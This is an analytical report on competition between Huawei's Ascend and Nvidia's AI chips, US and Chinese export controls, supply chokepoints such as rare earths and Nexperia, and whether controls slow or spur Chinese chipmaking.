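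Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA, whereas Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Both may be right about different users. DeepSeek has engineers who write their own kernels and gets Huawei's help when something breaks, while a Malaysian telecoms company would want software that works from the first day.

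UDN reports that Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip business, says CUDA matters less than it did two years ago because developers have new tools for training large models. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for language models because most of their computing time goes into a few operations, so a few well-written kernels cover much of the work. CUDA's advantage is larger in science and engineering, where users depend on thousands of specialised programs that nobody has rewritten for Ascend.

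Heavy use by Chinese laboratories could help Huawei improve its chips and software faster. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia built much of its lead by working with top AI companies, whose heavy use exposed software faults and hardware weaknesses. Nvidia then fixed the software and adjusted the next chip. Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, and may share more about their models than secretive Western companies do. DeepSeek and Huawei have already tuned calculation and communication together on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. Because DeepSeek publishes its code, foreign Ascend owners would get the benefit for free. But developers need plenty of Huawei's chips for this to work, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

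SMIC is a weaker substitute for TSMC than Huawei is for Nvidia. It has no process comparable to TSMC's 3 nm, and a designer who needs only 6 or 7 nm would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

### Does subsidised entry create rivals or remove them?

Even a successful Chinese entrant could eventually leave buyers with fewer sellers. Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, argued this in December 2024 when she opened an investigation into older types of chips made in China. She warned that state support let Chinese firms sell at artificially low prices and could eliminate competitors that lacked such support. Once those competitors had closed, the survivors could raise prices, and a newcomer would need years and billions of dollars to challenge them.

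Supporters argue that some monopolies last until a government pays for a challenger. Airlines still have a choice of two large aircraft makers because European governments supported Airbus for decades. The economists Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman modeled Japan's entry into DRAM between 1978 and 1983. Their model suggested that Japanese firms would have been uncompetitive at home and abroad without a protected home market, although the protection cost Japan more than it gained. Later events support both sides of the argument, since Japanese competition pushed Intel and most other American companies out of DRAM in the mid-1980s, but Samsung later overtook the Japanese.

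Solar panels are the usual example of what Chinese subsidies can do. In its 2022 report on solar supply chains, the International Energy Agency found that China had more than 80% of every stage of panel manufacturing, and that its policies had helped cut costs by more than 80%. Many foreign makers failed, including Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, which filed for insolvency in 2012. Buyers came to depend heavily on China, but the price rise that some had feared never came, because dozens of Chinese companies kept undercutting one another, often at a loss.

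Batteries followed a similar path, though more foreign makers survived. The average price of a lithium-ion pack fell from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $115 in 2024, according to the energy research firm BloombergNEF. China's CATL and BYD became the largest makers of electric-car batteries. South Korea's LG Energy Solution and Japan's Panasonic remained in business, but Sweden's Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025.

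Advanced chips differ from both products in ways that make a Chinese takeover less likely:

- Solar manufacturers could buy the best foreign production machines and later copy them. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines.
- A solar panel from a new supplier works with ordinary electrical equipment. An AI processor needs its own software.
- China built solar and battery factories far ahead of demand, which forced prices down. Its advanced chip factories are full.
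- A cheap panel a few years behind the best still produces useful power at low cost. A weaker AI processor may cost more to use than it saves on the purchase price.

The comparison works better for ordinary memory and mature-node chips, which are more standardised and which China can make with the machines it has.

A subsidy could make Huawei's processors competitive on price, at least for some work. The 950DT costs $37,255, and its price would have to fall to about $20,000 to match the memory bandwidth per dollar of Nvidia's $40,000 B300. To match the B300's FP4 arithmetic per dollar, it would have to fall to around $6,000. If Huawei sold 100,000 cards abroad at the smaller discount, it would give up $1.7 billion, roughly what the Big Fund paid for its latest stake in SMIC South. Beijing could afford that, but Chinese companies would have 100,000 fewer cards.

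Nvidia is in no danger of leaving the market. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that it earned $96.2 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Cheap Ascend chips would be a greater threat to new chip designers in countries such as India, which would have to compete with both Nvidia's performance and Huawei's subsidised prices.

Huawei also looks likely to last because it does not depend on foreign sales. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms to hold 86% of their home market for AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to UDN. Xu says China cannot let others decide whether it gets chips, so Huawei would probably keep many of its customers even if Washington lifted the controls. Those customers would also have already paid to move their software to Huawei's chips.

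### Pressure on Nvidia without exports

Competition from Chinese chipmakers has already lowered Nvidia's prices in China. By early 2024, Chinese companies thought the weakened chips Nvidia made to comply with export controls were no longer much better than cheaper domestic ones, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gordon (2024). That May, Reuters reported that some sellers were offering the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China at the time, for over 10% less than Huawei's 910B.

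This pressure weakens when Nvidia cannot compete for the customer. Nvidia restarted production of the better H200 for China in 2026, but conflicting American and Chinese demands held up deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware. H200 sales under the new licences made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, Huxiu reports, and Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no such sales to China. A price cut would not win back buyers that the two governments stop Nvidia from supplying.

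Chinese chip sellers have continued to compete with one another without Nvidia. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors in 2026 and gave up some it had meant to use itself, according to Reuters reporting in Huxiu. Even so, the memory shortage drove up Chinese sellers' prices.

There is little sign that Huawei has restrained Nvidia's prices outside China. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 117% in a year, and customers were competing for its chips. Huawei may put pressure on those prices later. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China was helping competitors win customers and developers, who could eventually make Huawei's products good enough to sell elsewhere.

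Huawei's bid may already have helped Egypt. The US government began organising its own offer only after it learned of Huawei's. In September, a day after China's president, Xi Jinping, left Cairo, Egypt's communications minister met a group of American data-centre developers, according to Arab News. If the competition leads to a lower price or faster delivery, Egypt will have benefited even if it never buys Huawei's Ascend chips, but neither side has published its terms.

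## The case that Chinese capacity splits the market

Egypt received rival offers because the American and Chinese governments both wanted its business. Inside China, the same governments have kept most of Nvidia's best chips from companies that want them. The argument that Chinese capacity will split the market starts from these limits on trade. They are likely to last because China can tolerate them now that it makes its own AI processors. Meanwhile, hardware and software on the two sides diverge, other countries come under pressure to choose a side, and costs rise because companies design and build the same things twice. The evidence for the limits is strong, but it is weaker for the later parts of the argument.

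### Who kept the H20 and H200 out of China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to be weak enough to sell in China under US export rules. The US government still blocked sales in April 2025, at an expected cost to Nvidia of $5.5 billion, then allowed them again in July, according to The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. A month later, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chips sold to China in return for export approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

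By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials discouraged the largest technology companies from using the H20 and even banned it, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) reports that they also stopped government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

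Much the same happened with the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and the formal rule followed in January. The rule set several conditions, according to Financial Express. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test them. Because the chips come from Taiwan, testing them in the United States takes them through American customs, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

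Chinese companies wanted to place large orders for Nvidia's H200 chips. Their government held emergency meetings and considered requiring every buyer to take a set proportion of domestic chips too, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). For a time, American and Chinese rules also contradicted each other, leaving a company that obeyed both with nowhere to install the chips. Tom's Hardware explains that Washington required Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

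Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing loosened its limits slightly that month. It told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors to run finished models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November, says that several large internet companies had since received about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 were being held in Hong Kong until China approved their import to the mainland, according to two unnamed people.

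That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October and less than $1 billion in the quarter before. Even if all of those sales were of the chips in Hong Kong, the chips would have sold for less than $6,000 each. An eight-chip server sold for about $300,000, or $37,500 per chip, before prices rose sharply. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of these chips as sales, other sellers may own some of them, or the sources may have exaggerated. If the figure is right, the warehouses hold as much computing power as Huawei will produce in about eight months of 2026.

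The United States bars Nvidia from selling its newest processors to China, and China keeps out most of the older ones that the United States permits. Washington has never let Nvidia sell China its newer Blackwell chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes, and Congress may soon put that ban into law. In early December 2026 American rules still allowed licensed sales of the older H200, but Beijing had not approved large imports and Nvidia was shipping none to China. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without announcing a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

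### Tariffs, and the chips that still cross the border

The United States also discourages imports of Chinese chips. They face a 50% tariff, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, so a Chinese chip has to be more than a third cheaper than an untaxed rival to win on price. In December 2024, Katherine Tai opened an investigation of China's mature-node chips. It led to a further duty a year later, but the Trump administration set the rate at zero until June 2027. These duties apply only to chips imported on their own. A Chinese controller inside a washing machine enters at the washing machine's rate, so the duties miss a large part of the trade in mature-node chips.

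China's exports of integrated circuits reached $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, up 111% from a year earlier, Global Times reports. This is weaker evidence against a split than it appears, because memory prices multiplied over the same period, so the value could double without China exporting many more chips. The total also includes the output of foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi. Still, exports on this scale show that ordinary chips continue to move between China and the rest of the world in enormous quantities, whatever happens in the market for AI processors.

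### Is Nvidia's share of China really zero?

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He has repeated the claim since, and people often cite it as proof that the market has already split, but other measures produce quite different results.

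Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). Nvidia's sales to customers headquartered in China were $7.9 billion in the quarter to late July, about 8% of its revenue, according to a company filing cited in Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

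| Measure | Nvidia's position | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, October 2025 | 0% | Apparently new, legal sales of data-centre AI chips in China |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | 34% of units | Accelerators of unspecified types, perhaps including smuggled ones |
| Nvidia's filing, quarter to July 2026 | $7.9 billion | All products sold to companies based in China |
| Licensed sales, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | H200s and related processors |
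| Reported orders, October 2026 | Over $35 billion | RTX Pro 5500 cards, not yet delivered |

Few of the 678,000 chips IDC counted can have been licensed H200s, since hardly any had arrived by July. They were probably a mixture of weaker permitted cards, older stock and smuggled processors. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). One smuggled B200 has the rated FP8 speed of four or five of Huawei's Ascend 950s, so depending on the mixture, Nvidia's share of units could be far above or far below its share of computing power.

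The $7.9 billion covers a different group of buyers. A company based in China can install Nvidia chips in Malaysia, so Nvidia has lost a much larger share of its sales inside China than of its sales to Chinese companies.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card weak enough to comply with American export rules, CNA reports. The orders are worth nearly three times the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from AI processors in 2026. They may not all be filled, and Beijing requires approval even for Nvidia chips that America permits. But if the cards arrive, it will be hard to describe China as closed to Nvidia.

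### Why the limits are likely to last

A ban on imports does less damage when domestic companies make a substitute. Beijing has followed this logic closely, pushing companies away from the H20 once Chinese chips were no longer much worse and reserving the better H200 for training, where the Ascend is weakest. This is the best evidence that Chinese capacity makes import limits more durable. It also suggests that Beijing will tighten its rules on training chips once Huawei can supply good enough ones.

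SMIC's accounts are weaker evidence of a split than they appear. The share of its revenue from customers in China rose to 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026. But compared with the second quarter of 2025, American customers' spending fell only from $285 million to about $250 million, while Chinese customers' spending rose 56%. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said the company had shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster, according to Global Times. Most of the rise in China's share therefore reflects rapid domestic growth during a shortage, not the loss of foreign customers.

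Analysts expect further separation. Morgan Stanley forecasts that domestic suppliers will hold 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, which would leave foreign suppliers with about 90 billion yuan ($13 billion). Tom's Hardware reports that the broker Bernstein thinks Nvidia's share could fall to about 8%, from 66% in 2024, partly because Beijing is pushing domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. Bernstein's forecast assumes political limits, so it isn't evidence that those limits will last.

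The limits are bearable but uncomfortable for China. An H200 server with eight chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Before the November rule on rented computing, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% in response to the rule, and SMIC's rose by as much as 9%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), which also reports the institute's estimates.

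Those movements reflect a conflict inside China between chipmakers, which gain from separation, and the companies that use chips, which lose from it. Beijing objects loudly to the American limits while keeping its own, which suggests it wants access to foreign chips on terms that still protect Huawei.

Chinese capacity is also less separate than it appears from the finished processors, because SMIC prints all of its advanced chips on Dutch machines. A complete split would therefore harm SMIC's factories, which make a partial split tolerable.

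### Do standards drift apart?

Some technical separation is visible. Huawei connects its processors through its own system, UnifiedBus, which does the job that NVLink does for Nvidia, according to UDN. A customer cannot plug an Ascend into an NVLink rack. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model for tuning. The programming platforms also differ, as the previous section explained.

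Incompatible hardware can exist without a geopolitical split. Google's AI processors, for example, also use their own network and software. For most users, the model matters more than how the chips are connected, and DeepSeek released V4's weights in standard formats that also run on Nvidia's chips. A company in Brazil can download a Chinese model and run it on American processors without using Huawei's software. Tools such as TileLang, which work on both kinds of chip, narrow the difference further.

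So far, the two sides have separate machines but share many models. A leading Chinese model that ran well only on Chinese chips would be a much clearer sign of fragmentation than another connection standard would.

### The countries in between

American pressure on other countries began with Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the US government issued guidance that using the company's Ascend chips "risks violating" its export rules, and advised buyers to check that suppliers had the necessary authorisations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. China's commerce ministry answered that anyone who helped apply the American measures might be breaking Chinese rules, according to *Νέοι τριγμοί στις σχέσεις ΗΠΑ-Κίνας με επίκεντρο τα τσιπ* in Cyprus's Philenews. A Malaysian company that does business in the US and China could therefore face trouble from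 Washington for buying Ascend chips, and from Beijing for publicly refusing them on American advice.

The rule of November 2026 goes further because it concerns Nvidia's chips, which many more countries depend on. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the best processors but could apparently rent them legally in these countries. The US government now maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, which could make past contracts violations.

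Data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers. If an operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the operator later rents them to Chinese customers.

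Designers in the five newly controlled countries of Southeast Asia and South America face a related restriction. Under the American rules, foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors. A designer now generally needs approval or authorisation if it or its parent company comes from China or one of the five countries. A Singaporean start-up with no ties to China could therefore find it harder to get a chip made at TSMC.

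Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July and told data-centre operators that companies from outside China must provide more than half of their business. In practice, this makes many operators choose between Chinese tenants and American chips, even if their governments make no such choice. Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, one of at least four chip bills described in The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

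Governments have mostly tried to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. Singapore said it was studying the rule and discussing its scope with American officials, according to India TV's *China calls new US semiconductor restrictions 'economic coercion' ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports, yet in September it was still leaning towards Huawei for its government project. The United States is also courting partners directly, with Trump promoting closer cooperation on AI with India, Australia and Japan in November, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

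A country that bought only from Huawei would not get enough chips, so a country's compliance with American rules does not show that it prefers the American side.

### What does separation cost?

Chip design has high fixed costs, so splitting the market makes each chip more expensive. If a design costs $1 billion and the world needs 10 million chips, one design for everyone adds $100 to each chip. If the market splits into parts of 8 million and 2 million, and each part pays for its own design, the larger part pays $125 per chip and the smaller part pays $500. Samirul Ariff Othman warns of this duplicated investment and loss of scale in Kwang and Lee. Ordinary competition also duplicates work, since Nvidia and AMD both pay to design accelerators, but buyers gain because they can choose between them. In a split market, the duplication is wasteful because each buyer can get only one of the designs.

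Estimates for the whole economy vary widely because they describe different kinds of separation. The best-known comes from Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), they calculated that self-sufficient supply chains in every major region would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65%. No government is close to that level of self-sufficiency, and two blocs that each contained several regions would presumably pay less.

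The International Monetary Fund's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023) put the cost of divided trade at between 0.2% and 7% of world output, depending on how severe the division was and how easily economies adjusted. With technological separation added, some countries could lose 8 to 12%. These estimates cover far more than chips, so they don't show what a split in AI processors alone would cost.

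Forecasts of lost sales depend on assumptions about demand outside China. In *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020), Boston Consulting Group estimated that American chip companies would lose 37% of their revenue if Washington banned all sales to Chinese customers. Washington stopped well short of a full ban, and the AI boom then brought Nvidia more orders than it could fill. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year. Nvidia expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). They could both be right if Jefferies is counting only the cancelled orders and Nvidia is including the sales that replace them.

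For now, the split mainly hurts Chinese users. IDC's growth rates imply that China received only about 5% more accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue more than doubled. The worldwide memory shortage explains part of this, but China would have more computing power if either government relaxed its limits.

### Would selling Nvidia chips to China slow Huawei down?

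Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a $50 billion market, along with the income and developers it needs to become a global rival. In a late 2026 interview reported in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he called the restrictions a mistake that is "hard to unwind". Some officials agreed. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, held that American chips would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, made a similar case for the H20 in Semafor's *Debatable* (2025).

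Critics care more about how much computing power China has. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called Nvidia's chips "the one thing holding China back in AI", according to Asia Financial. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, disputed the claim that Huawei was catching up. He argued in a December 2025 letter that Huawei's progress depended on illegally obtained foreign parts and that its next chip would be a step backwards, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

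Moolenaar's prediction has held up fairly well. An Ascend 950 has less rated computing power than the 910C it replaces. By the earlier estimates, the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2025 add up to about 580,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly all of those chips depended on foreign memory. The Ascends it will make with Chinese memory in 2026 add up to about 500,000. Huawei's total will still rise in 2026, to about 880,000, but only because it has foreign memory left to use.

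Much of the disagreement is about whether Nvidia's chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. Suppose Beijing allowed in 200,000 H200s, each with about twice the FP8 speed of an Ascend 950. If Chinese companies then cancelled orders for 400,000 Ascends, China's computing power would stay the same and Huawei would lose more than a quarter of its 2026 sales. If they cancelled none, Huawei would lose nothing and China would gain computing power equal to almost a quarter of Huawei's output. The second outcome is much more likely while Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so the critics have the stronger argument for the next year or two.

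Huang's case is stronger in the long run and for software. Extra income does little for Huawei while its suppliers lack memory and chipmaking machines, but every laboratory that switches to its Ascend chips helps improve its software tools. Selling H200s to China would keep some of those developers on Nvidia's platform. Beijing evidently sees this as a serious risk, because otherwise it would have less reason to restrict a chip that its own companies want. Those restrictions also undermine Huang's remedy, because US export licenses don't get H200s through Chinese customs.

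Senator Todd Young told Semafor that both arguments made sense to him and that Washington needed a way to measure which chips an adversary should have. Since then, a controversy involving Huang has strengthened support in Congress for the tighter limits that critics want. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that US authorities suspect of helping to smuggle chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days later.

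Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments may provide some evidence. If Chinese laboratories move their main training runs to Ascends in 2027, after avoiding them while H200s were available, Huang will have been right about developers. If Huawei's output follows its supply of memory and wafers, lost Nvidia sales will have done little to speed it up. The best test would come if Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong all at once. Analysts could then see whether ByteDance and Alibaba cancelled Ascend orders and whether Huawei had to cut its prices. A gradual release would be harder to interpret, because Beijing could admit only enough Nvidia chips to cover Huawei's shortfall.

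## What each government can still withhold

AI processors are only one of the goods that Washington and Beijing can keep from each other. A government has leverage if it can impose a cost on another country by cutting off a supply. The size of the cost depends on what the buyer can use instead and how long the switch takes. Roughly:

cost = loss per month without the part × (months needed to replace it − months of stock)

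The damage from withholding a part doesn't depend on its price. A carmaker that has one month's stock of a ten-cent transistor and needs four months to test another supplier's may lose three months of production. The seller also loses income, and its leverage declines over time because buyers who fear a cutoff start looking for substitutes.

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways states use networks that run through companies under their authority. They can deny adversaries access to the network (the "chokepoint effect") and gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The paper's main cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by its result, a bargaining advantage over others.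 Two disputes in 2025 tested how much advantage chokepoints give when both sides have them.

### Design software for rare earths

In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earth elements, some of which go into the strong magnets in car motors and weapons. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Factories abroad soon ran short, and Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May.

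The American reply included restrictions on chip-design software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to *US lifts chip design software curbs on China*, a Reuters story published by InnovationAus. On 23 May, the Commerce Department sent Siemens a letter restricting sales to China (Siemens, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and another on 2 July that withdrew the restrictions immediately (Synopsys, 2025). A source familiar with the American discussions told Reuters that the US had "escalated to de-escalate". In exchange for the withdrawal, China agreed to review applications to export the controlled minerals.

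The two cuts took effect at different speeds. Chinese engineers could keep using software they had already installed, and chips take so long to design that the loss would have affected factories much later. The magnet shortage stopped assembly lines within weeks. A long ban on software might have hurt China more, but both governments ended their cuts before that became clear.

The restriction also hurt the American side. Reuters reports that Synopsys's revenue for the quarter fell short of Wall Street estimates and its shares dropped nearly 18.5%. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, blamed disrupted design work in China and problems at a large foundry customer. According to DIGITIMES, he said that even a six-week ban had made Chinese customers hesitate over long-term investments. Some of them may turn to Chinese tools. Qiyunfang, a company linked to Huawei and SiCarrier, said in October 2025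 that more than 20,000 engineers were using its software. Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente* cautions that nobody has verified that figure.

Both governments used or threatened the same kinds of restrictions again that autumn. China extended its controls to products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and President Trump threatened a complete ban on "critical software", according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). A truce followed within weeks. It was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire on 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

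Exporters still need Chinese licences for these minerals, so Beijing can slow deliveries without formally ending the truce. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still urging China to carry out its promises "fully and immediately". Negotiations had mostly returned the United States to its position in early 2025, a poor result given its control of the design software.

### Nexperia and the ten-cent chip

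Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, makes simple chips for jobs such as running windscreen wipers and opening car windows. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law for the first time since 1952 to stop Nexperia from moving production capabilities out of Europe. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Nexperia's chief executive at the time of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. A Dutch court then suspended him and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee. On 4 October China blocked exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

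Nexperia's European and Chinese operations depended on each other. The wafers came from Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of shipments left from a packaging plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Bloomberg's *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025) reports that by the end of October, Honda had halved output at its Canadian factory and shut its Mexican one. European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production within days.

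Nexperia's market share is a poor guide to the damage the company could do. Caixin Global's *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain* (2025) puts the share at about 5% of the world market for discrete car chips, which perform a single function. Wetzel's *Chip shortage puts German carmakers in a tight spot* (2025) gives 40% of "the global market" without saying which market. Even 5% was enough to stop factories, because the parts are in the control units of almost every car, and Volkswagen and the parts maker Bosch might have needed months to change suppliers, according to Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025).

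China eased the export ban in November after the truce between Trump and Xi, and the Dutch government suspended its order, but Nexperia remained split. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that the company's European headquarters had stopped sending wafers to China, citing unpaid bills. The Chinese side found domestic wafer makers, began trial production in the summer of 2026 and expected to have an all-Chinese supply chain for its three main product lines by the end of the year. Jacobs reports in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* that the Dutch side had an internal goal of getting 90% of its production from outside China by mid-2026.

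If both plans work, neither side will be able to use its chokepoint again, and the chokepoints will have lasted little more than a year, at a high price to the company. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from its owner and three other defendants, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

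Simple chips were easier to replace than most other things the two sides can withhold. The last column below is a judgement based on these cases and earlier sections, since nobody has measured it.

| Supply | Who can cut it | Substitutes | How soon a cut would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | United States | Chinese tools, mostly for less advanced designs | A year or more |
| Service and parts for DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Chinese engineers and grey-market parts | Probably months |
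| Photoresist | Japan | Almost none for immersion machines | Months |
| Refined magnet rare earths | China | 9% of world refining in 2024 | Weeks |
| Simple car chips packaged in China | China | Other makers, after testing | Weeks |

Japan and the Netherlands hold much of the strongest leverage over Chinese chipmaking, and both have their own exporters to protect. China can use its own leverage without any other government's agreement.

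### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

Some of the debate about export controls is about what would have happened without them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC might by now be second only to TSMC in AI chips if it had received the EUV machine that ASML was about to deliver in 2019, and the many that would probably have followed. Nobody can check this, but SMIC's long struggle with multi-patterning makes it plausible that the EUV ban greatly reduced China's output.

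*China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the controls limited China's access in the short term, but finds that they also made its push for self-reliance more urgent and better organised. Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, counters that the United States never restricted machines for making solar cells, yet China now dominates that industry too, and the toolmaker Naura is a leader in both solar and chip equipment. Chinese toolmakers can therefore take over a market without export controls, but the controls may still have helped them in chips, because SMIC preferred American machines until it could no longer count on them.

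The best statistical evidence comes from an older rule. In 2006 the US government drafted a list of 77 product categories that exporters would need a licence to sell for military use in China, but it dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to their earlier averages, the affected firms' imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries combined, so other countries did not fill the gap. The same firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

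So one rule both cut supply and raised investment. But patents do not necessarily lead to working machines, and *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports less encouraging results for China. American blacklisting raised firms' research spending relative to their size by 16.58% in the following year, but had little or even a negative effect on research output.

Export controls reduce an industry's output at first but can also lead it to invest more and grow faster, so their net effect depends on the period considered. Suppose that without controls an industry would make 100 units in the first year and grow 20% a year, while with controls it would make 50 and grow 35% a year. Its annual output with controls would be higher from the seventh year, and its cumulative output from the tenth. These figures are invented, but they show how a policy can succeed for most of a decade and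 still leave its target stronger. Someone who expects the next few years to settle who leads in AI will care mostly about the early loss.

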